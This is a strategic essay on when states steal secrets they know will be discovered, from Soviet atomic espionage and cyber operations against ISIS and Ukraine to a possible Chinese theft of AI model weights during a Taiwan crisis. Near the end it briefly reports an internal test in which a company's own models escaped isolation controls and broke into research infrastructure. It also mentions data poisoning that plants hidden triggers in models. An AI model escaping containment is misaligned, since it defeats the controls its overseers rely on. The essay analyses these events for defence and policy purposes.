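A stolen weapon design can still work after the theft is discovered. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Fuchs confessed in January 1950 and went to prison in Britain, but the United States could not have stopped the Soviet copy from working by changing its own bombs.

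Washington knew about some of the spying long before the Soviet atomic test. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with papers that exposed a Soviet spy ring. One of its members was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had passed on atomic secrets. He was no longer useful as a spy after he was exposed, but the information he had already given Moscow was still just as useful.

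The Soviet Union still tried hard to hide its atomic spies. Fuchs went on supplying information after the war, which Moscow would have lost if he had been caught in 1945. Moscow was also allied with the countries it was stealing from and had a good deal to lose from an open quarrel. The atomic spies are therefore good evidence that a stolen design stays useful after the theft is discovered, but not that a state will accept being caught to get one.

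Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union only a year or two in building an atomic bomb, because even with a stolen design it still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. A state that steals a secret with lasting value may need years to use it, which gives the victim time to respond in other ways.

### Spying or attacking: Operation Glowing Symphony

Hackers can often use the same access either to spy or to attack, but they may lose that access if they attack. This choice caused an open argument in the United States during the campaign against Islamic State.

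NPR's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS* describes how an American military task force spent the spring and summer of 2016 getting into the network that ISIS used to publish its magazines and videos, partly through a phishing e-mail. A Marine reservist noticed that the group managed its worldwide distribution through just ten core accounts and servers. Many of the servers were outside Syria and Iraq and also held other people's data, so the team spent months running small missions to show that it could delete the group's files without touching data stored next to them, such as hospital records.

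The main attack, Operation Glowing Symphony, began that autumn. Operators logged in as the group's own staff, deleted files and changed passwords to lock people out. They took screenshots as they worked, to preserve some intelligence. The first night's work took about six hours.

The intelligence agencies had reason to object, since a propagandist who loses his account will open another that analysts then have to find. In a 2017 essay for Harvard's Belfer Center, Ash Carter, who had been defence secretary at the time, complained that when Cyber Command produced something useful, the agencies tended to delay it or try to prevent its use. He would have understood this if the military had been getting a steady stream of intelligence that troops could act on, "but we weren't".

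Documents the government later released support his account of the delays. Vavra (2020), in *Top Secret documents show Cyber Command's growing pains*, quotes a briefing that says Cyber Command could not carry out an activity, redacted in the release, as originally planned because of the time needed to settle other agencies' objections. Some missions also had to wait for cabinet-level talks. C4ISRNET (2020) reports that a review 30 days into the operation found the process for coordinating with other agencies fairly mature but untried at this speed and scale.

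Carter's argument for overruling the spies is weaker than it looks, because if the United States knew little about Islamic State, each remaining source may have been worth more. The value of those particular accounts depends on how much they were revealing, which isn't public. His low opinion of Cyber Command is also based on a short period, since he left office in January 2017, only months after the main attack. Participants told NPR that six months after the attack began, most of the group's media servers were down and the group had not been able to rebuild them. But the participants had an interest in calling the operation a success, and ground forces were driving the group out of its territory at the same time.

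The operators also found a way to attack without giving up all their access. In a second phase, they caused slow downloads, dropped connections and failed logins that looked like ordinary computer trouble. Islamic State members quarrelled over uploads that had never arrived. Three years after the first night, the task force was still inside the group's networks. Disguising sabotage as a fault helps conceal the operation, much as the sighting flights helped conceal Ultra, but it limits how much damage an attacker can do at once.

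Russian hackers have also limited what they lose by attacking by keeping a second way in. In a talk that SC Media reported on, Mandiant researchers described a Ukrainian organisation that the GRU had entered through its firewall in April 2021. The hackers wiped its computers early in the invasion, then came back through the same firewall and wiped them again.

Whether a state gives up its access to a network to sabotage it may depend as much on who decides as on how valuable the access is. American intelligence agencies had a formal chance to object before Cyber Command acted. In 2018 the Trump administration replaced the approval rules with faster ones, which probably made it harder for objections to block an operation. Outsiders don't know whether anyone in Moscow could have objected before Sandworm destroyed its access to Kyivstar.

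### Russian spying during the war

In a Carnegie Endowment study, Jon Bateman judged that intelligence collection was likely the main focus of Russian hacking in Ukraine all along, but found that it brought little military benefit in 2022. For example, Russian artillery seemed to rely on drones rather than hacking to find its targets.

In RUSI's *Russia’s Cyber Campaign Shifts to Ukraine’s Frontlines*, the analyst Dan Black writes that several Russian units shifted their spying from civilian targets towards soldiers' phones and computers in the months before Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. Ukrainian soldiers coordinate through apps such as Signal, whose encryption Russia probably can't break, so hackers trick soldiers into linking their accounts to a device that Russia controls. That device then receives every new message. Centre 16 of the FSB has also tried to steal message files from computers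 that soldiers had already linked to their phones.

Russia also takes phones from captured or dead soldiers, and Sandworm gave Russian ground troops instructions and equipment for extracting Telegram and Signal messages from them. Ukraine's security service says Sandworm also used captured devices to try to spread malware, which CyberScoop reports targeted the settings of Starlink terminals. A Ukrainian expert told Black that when Russia captures a phone, it can keep reading the group chat of the soldier's unit for another month.

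All of this information loses its value with time. The soldiers in a group chat can remove a captured phone in seconds if they think of it, so a linked account is useful only while nobody notices it. Black argues against dismissing the military value of such spying, citing a November 2023 strike on Ukraine's 128th Mountain Assault Brigade that investigators traced to a soldier's Signal account. Bateman could judge only the first year of the war, so they may both be right about the periods they studied.

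Some wartime information also loses its value with time. In May 2025 American, British and other allied agencies disclosed that the GRU's Unit 26165 had spent years hacking logistics and technology companies involved in sending aid to Ukraine. The hackers sought details such as the contents, route and destination of shipments. They also targeted about 10,000 internet-connected cameras, roughly 80% of them in Ukraine and most of the rest in neighbouring countries, to watch places such as border crossings and railway stations. A train's route is of little use once the train has arrived, even if nobody discovers the theft, so the hackers had reason to work fast. They still had reason to stay hidden, because Ukraine's partners could reroute the next train if they learned of the theft. To conceal themselves, the hackers worked through hijacked home and office routers, some close to the victims.

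### Has any state stolen openly in wartime?

There is little public evidence of states carrying out wartime thefts that they knew would be detected, and most of it comes from cases where something other than the theft exposed the state responsible.

When Russia captures a soldier's phone, for example, his unit usually knows that it has lost him and may guess that it has lost the phone. But Russia gets the phone as a by-product of fighting, not by choosing a noisy theft over a quiet one.

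A state comes closer to accepting exposure for theft when it steals files and then destroys data, as the GRU routinely did in Ukraine. Once the wiper runs, the victim knows that someone was inside and can assume that files were stolen. Accepting this is reasonable if the files stay valuable after the victim knows. But the theft is over by then, and the state accepts the exposure for the sake of the sabotage.

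Front personas such as CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn publicise some thefts to embarrass or frighten the victim. Because the gain comes from exposure, these leaks are weak evidence of how much risk Russia would take to obtain something it wanted to keep and use.

The clearest precedent is a physical raid in February 1942, when British paratroopers dismantled parts of a radar at a German station in Bruneval, on the French coast, and took them home by sea. The Germans were certain to notice, but the raid was still worthwhile. Germany used that type of radar across Europe and could not replace it quickly, so what the British learned from the parts stayed useful. If the paratroopers had stolen a codebook instead, the Germans could have changed the code.

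Warring states have mostly wanted locations, plans and messages, which soon go out of date. A new weapon may take longer to build than the war lasts, so states have had little reason to steal a design openly during the fighting. The lack of modern cases of open theft therefore doesn't show that states would refuse to do it if a secret could help them soon. Victims also tend to keep quiet about thefts, but they can't hide a wiped phone network.

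### Will future hacking stay covert?

In *Cyber in the Shadows*, Manley (2022), a US Army special forces warrant officer, argues that future cyber operations will have to be clandestine or covert. Manley thinks that states hack rivals to apply pressure without starting a war, and that this works only while the victim tolerates it. A weak state that pushes a strong one too far will lose the war that follows. Concealment keeps the pressure below the level at which the victim would fight.

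He makes an exception for much weaker states such as North Korea, against which the United States can act openly if it wants to send a message. American officials did roughly this when they claimed credit for operations against Iran and Venezuela. He expects Washington to prefer secrecy against Russia or China, which could hit back hard.

Manley's argument is strongest in peacetime and in a crisis that leaders still hope to contain. Once two states are at war, hacking can no longer push them into war, so they no longer have that reason to hide it from each other. They still have that reason to hide it from countries that have not joined the fighting, which may help explain why Russia denied attacking Poland's energy system.

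He may still be right that most hacking will stay hidden, for a reason he does not emphasise. Scholars debate whether cyber conflict is mainly a contest between intelligence services, a question Chesney and Smeets put to a panel in *Cyber Conflict as an Intelligence Contest*. If it is, most operations will seek information that loses its value once the victim discovers the theft, and spies will hide them in war as carefully as the Allies hid Ultra. Neither his reason nor this one applies with much force to a state that expects to fight its victim anyway and wants information that will stay useful after discovery. Such a state needs to hide only until it has copied the information.

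## A Taiwan crisis in which frontier AI weights look decisive

The weights of a leading AI model stay useful after their owner discovers a theft, so a state might steal them without caring whether it was caught. In Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, part of a 2024 essay series, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that a rival state that understood the stakes would "pay any cost to infiltrate the AI labs". He compared losing the weights to Nazi Germany getting an exact copy of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos. A crisis over Taiwan could give China a reason to try. The argument that it would has five premises:

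1. Leaders in Beijing believe that the weights of a leading American model would help them within the crisis itself.
2. They expect that being caught would cost them little more than the crisis already costs.
3. The weights keep their value after the owner knows about the theft.
4. China already has usable access to a laboratory that holds the weights, or can get it in time.
5. Nothing else China could do would serve it as well.

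If all five conditions hold, China should steal the weights even if it expects the United States to find out. It would still hide the theft until it had finished copying them.

Premises 1, 2 and 5 depend on what Chinese leaders believe, and those leaders could act on a mistake. The conclusion may be unlikely even if each premise is fairly likely. If each had an independent 70% chance of holding, all five would hold only 17% of the time. The premises are not really independent, though, because a war that removes China's fear of blame would probably also cut its access to American networks.

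### Would the weights help within the crisis?

To run a stolen model, a thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, the network design that the weights fit into. According to RAND (2024), a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND estimated that the computing would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so ten billion tokens would cost less than $50,000. Even if the newest models cost a hundred times as much to run, a government hacking unit could use one heavily for $5 million.

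Putting a stolen model to work across an army or an economy would be much harder. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) cites a 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that found the United States controlled about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%. Chinese companies already struggle to serve their own customers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

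Chinese engineers would also need time to adapt the model to their software and chips, and hackers would need time to learn what it does well. This could take days on smuggled American chips of the kind the model was built for, and probably longer on Chinese chips.

The gain from stealing a model depends on how much better it is than what China already has. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated that China's best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public American models on 3 December. The gap is wider in hacking, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of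 2025.

These comparisons cover only released models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American company finished a model two months before releasing it, a thief who took it as soon as it was finished would be about five months ahead of the best Chinese open model instead of three. Chinese companies may also have private models that are better than their open ones, which would narrow the gap.

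A few months can matter a lot if a model has just crossed an important threshold. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI first gave its highest rating for hacking ability to a model, Astra. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Stealing a model like this could give Chinese hackers in weeks abilities they might otherwise have waited half a year for.

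Some analysts doubt that this would change much. Uren (2026) wrote in June that freely available models had closed the gap, making the debate over restricting the best American hacking model moot. Epoch AI's October figure suggests that this was premature, at least for hacking. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal lead in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter. This is a good question about Taiwan, where the outcome would depend largely on ships, aircraft and missiles. In Ukraine, missiles did far more damage than hacking.

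Beijing may not want to be at the AI frontier. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) warns Americans against assuming that China shares their fixation on having the best model. He thinks China is trying to spread cheap, good-enough models as widely as possible. China blocks American AI services at home, and as of April it had not bought any of the advanced chips that Washington had recently agreed to sell it.

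He also describes why Chinese leaders might distrust a stolen model. Researchers have shown that as few as 250 documents in a model's training data can plant a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. A leak of Anthropic's code revealed a routine meant to poison models built to copy the company's product. During a crisis, China would have little time to check a rival's model for traps before relying on it.

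But Lohn thinks China's motives for stealing AI are growing. The best models have begun to give a tactical advantage in hacking, and Anthropic had not made its Mythos model generally available. He says that if China wants to know what Mythos can do, "they have to steal it".

American behaviour could also persuade Beijing that the weights matter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (June 2026) mentions a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers at the NSA to work on offensive hacking. The same month, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington sees these models as weapons.

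Some people in Chinese AI worry about American control of the technology. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a widely read blog post by a DeepSeek researcher who doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. The post is one engineer's view and isn't evidence of what Xi Jinping's government thinks.

Beijing could therefore plausibly expect stolen weights to help its hackers in a crisis that lasted more than a few weeks, but it would have much less reason to expect the weights to decide the outcome.

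### Would being caught cost little more?

China would enter a Taiwan crisis with more to lose than Russia had when it attacked Viasat, because the United States has not yet imposed many of the penalties it could. Just Security proposes three stages of punishment for Chinese companies that copy American models. The first would restrict their access to American technology. The second would stop American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training and would sanction the individuals involved. The third would cut them off from the American financial system.

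The existing controls are also looser than they were. In January 2026 the Trump administration began reviewing sales of some advanced chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. A trade truce suspended until November 2026 a rule that extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones.

An invasion of Taiwan would probably bring most of these penalties whether or not China stole anything. A blockade might bring only some of them, so a theft could lead to considerably more.

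China might expect Washington to hold back. China has already retaliated by using its control over critical minerals, some of which the United States lacks the capacity to refine. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in September China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

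Beijing might also expect to get away with it for a while. Western governments took months to formally blame Russia for the attacks on Viasat and on Poland's energy system. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. A formal accusation could easily come after the crisis was over.

But Washington would not need a formal accusation to react. Few states could break into a leading AI company, and China would be the obvious suspect during a Taiwan crisis. American officials might see the theft as preparation for war, especially if China's military was already using the stolen model. That could bring the United States into the conflict, which could easily be worse for China than all available sanctions combined.

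Whether being caught costs much therefore depends mainly on whether Beijing still hopes to keep American forces out.

### Do the weights keep their value?

RAND describes at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The leaks involved the American company Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither company could disable the leaked copies, and a company whose weights China had stolen could not disable China's copies either.

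The owner can still reduce what a thief gains. If China wanted a stolen model mainly to find software flaws, an American company could use the same model to find and fix those flaws first. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may be temporary. But Lohn points out that installing a fix is often harder than writing it. Some systems can't easily be shut down for an update, and updates sometimes crash computers. A stolen hacking model would probably keep most of its value through a crisis lasting a few weeks.

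A stolen model loses value over time as better ones appear. If Chinese models continue to trail by three to seven months, the stolen model would outperform them for roughly that long, whether or not anyone discovered the theft.

AI companies also hold a secret that loses its value much faster than model weights. Lohn says they have a backlog of thousands of unfixed software flaws that their models have found. A thief could use a list of these flaws immediately, without special chips. But if the company knew about the theft, it could warn the software's makers, who could rush to fix the worst flaws. A state would therefore have much more reason to hide the theft of the list than the theft of the weights alone.

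This is the strongest of the five premises if China wants only one model for a single crisis. If it also wants later models, it has to protect its access.

### Could China get in in time?

RAND sorts attackers into five categories by the resources they can put into a single operation. The categories mark points on a continuous scale.

| Category | Typical attacker | Rough scale of the operation |
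|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal gang or disgruntled employee | Ten people for several months, up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state hacking unit, normal operation | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Leading state hacking unit, top-priority operation | 1,000 people for several years, up to $1 billion |

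Each of RAND's five security levels is meant to stop attackers in the matching category, so OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly at or just below the third level, should be able to stop OC3 attackers at most. On this scale, even a normal operation by a leading state hacking unit would have a good chance of success.

These judgements are least certain for the most capable attackers, OC4 and OC5, who matter most here. The 32 experts RAND consulted agreed far more about what weaker attackers could do. Many of the national security experts said that most of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, so RAND expects a count based on detected attacks to understate the danger.

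War could increase the danger further. RAND's feasibility scores for each kind of attack reflect whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk, and its analysis of states mostly assumes that they try to steal the weights in secret. A state that no longer minded being discovered could use methods that RAND's scores treat as too risky.

An acute crisis lasts days or weeks, while RAND describes an OC4 operation as a year of work and an OC5 operation as several years. AI has probably shortened these times since 2024, but China would still need to have done most of the work of stealing the weights before the crisis began. According to an August 2025 article in War on the Rocks, Chinese intelligence services were very likely already targeting American AI laboratories, and defences against a determined state take years to build, while models improve within months.

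If China already had access, it is not obvious why it would wait for a crisis to use it. American companies are tightening their security, so access that works today may be gone next year. Under the threshold rule, there is little reason to save access that won't last, so China should use it now. The best explanation for waiting is that copying the weights would expose the intruder. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and RAND notes that their size makes unauthorised copying easier to detect. An intruder who could not copy that much without setting off an alarm might stay hidden until the weights were worth losing access for.

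A loud theft in a crisis requires that China's access be good enough to reach the weights but not to copy them undetected, and that this access last until the crisis. If China could copy the weights undetected, it would probably already have done so.

An insider could shorten the preparation. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. But recruiting one during a crisis would be difficult, because companies and the FBI would be watching for it.

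#### Could any laboratory keep out a state that really tried?

People who work on AI security disagree about whether any company could withstand an OC5 operation. The more hopeful ones think a laboratory at RAND's fifth security level could have an 80–90% chance of keeping China out for two years, even if it were one of China's top few hacking priorities.

The sceptics reply that nobody can protect a file for two years against such an effort while using it every day. A commercial model has to be online for customers around the clock, which limits how far a company can isolate it. They also doubt that companies would accept the strictest measures, such as cutting off nearly all outside connections and controlling every supplier. In their experience, organisations tend to adopt weaker measures and treat them as equivalent.

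The sceptics are probably right about today's companies. OpenAI's October paper describes an internal test with reduced safeguards in which the company's own models got past controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of its research infrastructure. A state's hackers would have started from a different position, but the incident shows that a leading company's internal barriers had gaps in 2026.

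The disagreement matters less in a crisis than in peacetime. An OC5 operation takes years, so a company that could hold out for only a few months after an attacker began would still be safe from an operation that started with the crisis, but not from one that began in 2024.

### Would anything else serve as well?

China already has a cheaper way to get much of what the weights would provide. In distillation, a company asks a rival's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. American companies and officials accused Chinese ones of doing this throughout 2026:

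- In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting around its access restrictions, and Google described similar attempts.
- On 23 April, the White House accused foreign actors, mostly based in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". A day earlier the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously passed a bill against model theft, according to a report from the think tank CNAS (2026).
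- In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint warning. Kelley (2026), in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, quotes its description of the tactics as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, notes that it blamed AI companies based in China.
- In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found, in a joint report with another committee, that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

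These accusations are about companies copying a model's behaviour, mostly through its public service. They are not evidence that Chinese intelligence has stolen any weights, but they show that Chinese companies have tolerated being named. Just Security argues that the companies had suffered no meaningful consequences by then, so being named had done them little harm.

It is harder to say how much distillation has helped because, as Just Security notes, outsiders can't easily measure the gain from any one campaign. Anthropic says in a 2026 policy statement that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. Anthropic sells the models and wants the government to act, so it has a reason to describe the problem as serious, but its estimate fits the gaps Raschka and Epoch AI measured. The Chinese military may be benefiting too. TechRadar's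 *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*, from August 2026, says models from OpenAI and Anthropic were among those affected.

Distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers, is an excellent substitute for theft in peacetime but a poor one in a crisis. It takes time, and American companies could cut off suspicious customers much more aggressively if war seemed near. It also can't copy unreleased models, which are the ones most worth stealing.

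China could also rely on its own models. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each before users had received the update. A hacking unit that already has a model this good has less to gain from a better one. China also has engineers who understand its own models and would not suspect them of containing American traps.

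China could also sabotage the American laboratories. If Beijing mainly feared that the United States would use a better model against it, wiping the company's systems would help at once and would need no Chinese chips. A company probably keeps several copies of its weights, so the damage might be temporary, but a few weeks' interruption could be enough in a war. Sabotage would be more provocative than theft. China could do both by copying the weights before wiping the systems, as the GRU often did with files in Ukraine.

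Theft is therefore clearly better than the alternatives only if China wants an unreleased model much better than its own, has the chips to run it, and expects the crisis to last long enough for China to use it.

### Three versions of the crisis

All three quantities in the threshold rule change with the kind of crisis.

| Crisis | Gain from the weights | Cost of being caught | Value of keeping the access | Weakest premise |
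|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade without US forces | Small | Very high | High | Being caught costs little more |
| Open US–China war | Small at first, larger if the war is long | Low | Falls quickly | The weights would help in time |
| Crisis over AI progress | Potentially very large | High | High | The weights keep their value |

#### A blockade without American forces

Suppose China's navy stops ships from reaching Taiwan, and the United States protests and imposes sanctions but sends no forces. The argument fails first on the consequences of being caught. China's plan would depend on keeping American forces out, and the discovery of a break-in at an American AI company could help bring them in.

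The weights would also be of limited use. A blockade might last for months, long enough to put a stolen model to use, but it would depend mainly on warships. Stolen weights would matter more if Beijing expected the blockade to turn into a war and wanted better hacking tools ready, but then it would have even more reason to avoid provoking the war early.

China would probably keep trying to get into American laboratories quietly, as it has done with Volt Typhoon's targets. A sudden loss of caution would suggest that Beijing no longer expected the United States to stay out of a war over Taiwan.

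#### Open war between the United States and China

Once American and Chinese forces are fighting, sanctions and the risk of provoking Washington lose most of their power to deter China from stealing from an AI company in California.

In this case, the argument first fails at the claim that the weights would help in time. In a war that lasted two or three weeks, China would have to steal the model, get it running, use it to find exploitable flaws and attack through them before the fighting ended. Hackers with only one chance might well prefer to use the same access to sabotage the laboratory, since they could see the effect that day.

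A long war would make the weights more attractive, but China would probably lose its access to the American companies' networks early on. The companies would disconnect systems, check employees and perhaps move their models onto government networks. Commercial internet links between the two countries might not survive the first days. China would therefore have the strongest reason to steal the weights in the last hours before the war or the first hours after it began, much as Russia timed its attack on Viasat to the start of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The companies might get very little warning.

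#### A crisis caused by AI progress

In the third version, Beijing fears that the United States is about to gain a lead in AI that China could never close. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a crisis over AI could easily spread to Taiwan.

American AI leaders have given Beijing some reason for this fear. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He wants companies to slow down for this reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Chinese leaders who believed both statements could conclude that waiting was dangerous.

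The crisis would then be partly about the weights, so the gain from stealing them could be enormous. But if AI is improving as fast as Amodei says, a stolen model would be out of date within months, which weakens the claim that the weights keep their value. China would need later models too, so it would have a strong reason to keep its access hidden.

China would also need far more chips to build on a stolen model than to use it. Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has long argued for chip controls, but the point holds regardless of its interest in them. China has 14% of the world's high-end computing power and the US has 74%, so China can't keep up by copying a single model.

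The exception is a model that Chinese leaders believed could build its own successors with China's existing computing power. They might then accept almost any penalty for a single theft. This case comes closest to what Aschenbrenner predicted, and fear of exposure would protect the weights least here.

Even then, theft might not be the first choice. Some strategists expect great powers to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let it succeed. The two governments could also try to negotiate. Amodei welcomes White House steps in September towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, and he wants Washington to seek to coordinate with Beijing on AI safety while keeping its chip controls.

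### What follows for defenders

A state's fear of being caught protects AI companies least when the stakes are highest. A company relying on that fear would be reasonably safe during a blockade, when China would have a great deal to lose, but much less safe on the first day of a war.

The threat of punishment still helps before a war, and Washington can keep it credible by holding some penalties back. Just Security favours raising the pressure in steps, partly because going straight to the heaviest sanctions would give up leverage. The same reasoning applies to theft, because China would have less to lose by stealing the weights if the United States had already cut Chinese AI companies off from its chips, cloud services and financial system over distillation.

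In a war, detecting a theft only helps if it happens quickly enough to interrupt the copying. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, an intruder could copy them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. If the company had limited all traffic leaving the part of its network that stores the weights to ten megabits per second, the copying would take about 18 days.

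A company that took 14 days to discover the intruder, the median in Mandiant's cases, would lose the weights over the faster connection, but over the slower one it would have about four days left to act. A company that took 122 days, the median for espionage, would lose the weights either way. (The size and speeds are only illustrations.)

An incomplete copy of a model, unlike an incomplete set of stolen e-mails, is probably worth little, because the parts depend on one another and may not run at all without the rest. Interrupting the copying near the end can therefore still prevent most of the loss, provided that somebody has the authority to disconnect a system that earns the company money. If the company has to hold a meeting first, it may act too late.

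RAND points out that many people at an AI company need to use the model but few need to read its weights freely, so the company can have most users work through systems that allow use but resist copying. This protects the weights even from a thief who doesn't mind being caught.

Companies also need to catch slow, quiet copying before a crisis. Even a strict limit on outgoing traffic achieves little if an intruder has a year to copy the weights while staying below it.

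A company that discovers the theft of a model too late to stop it should still report it at once. The government and software makers could then start fixing the flaws the stolen model was most likely to find, and the armed forces could stop assuming that only they had it. Companies have commercial reasons to stay silent, and victims often do, but silence would give the thief weeks to use the model before defenders responded.

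In an October 2026 paper, OpenAI said that governments should require AI developers to secure the systems they control. In November it announced that an outside firm, Cathedral, would attack its defences using OpenAI's own models. Both steps are sensible, and testing with strong models is probably the best available way to imitate a state attacker. But a short exercise by a friendly firm can't show that a company would withstand a state that had prepared for years and no longer minded being caught.

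The government is offering AI companies help with energy, water, construction and perhaps finance. Lohn thinks Congress should first require assurances that the companies can protect the technology they build with that help. He describes the cybersecurity requirements in California's and New York's AI laws as generic and abstract.
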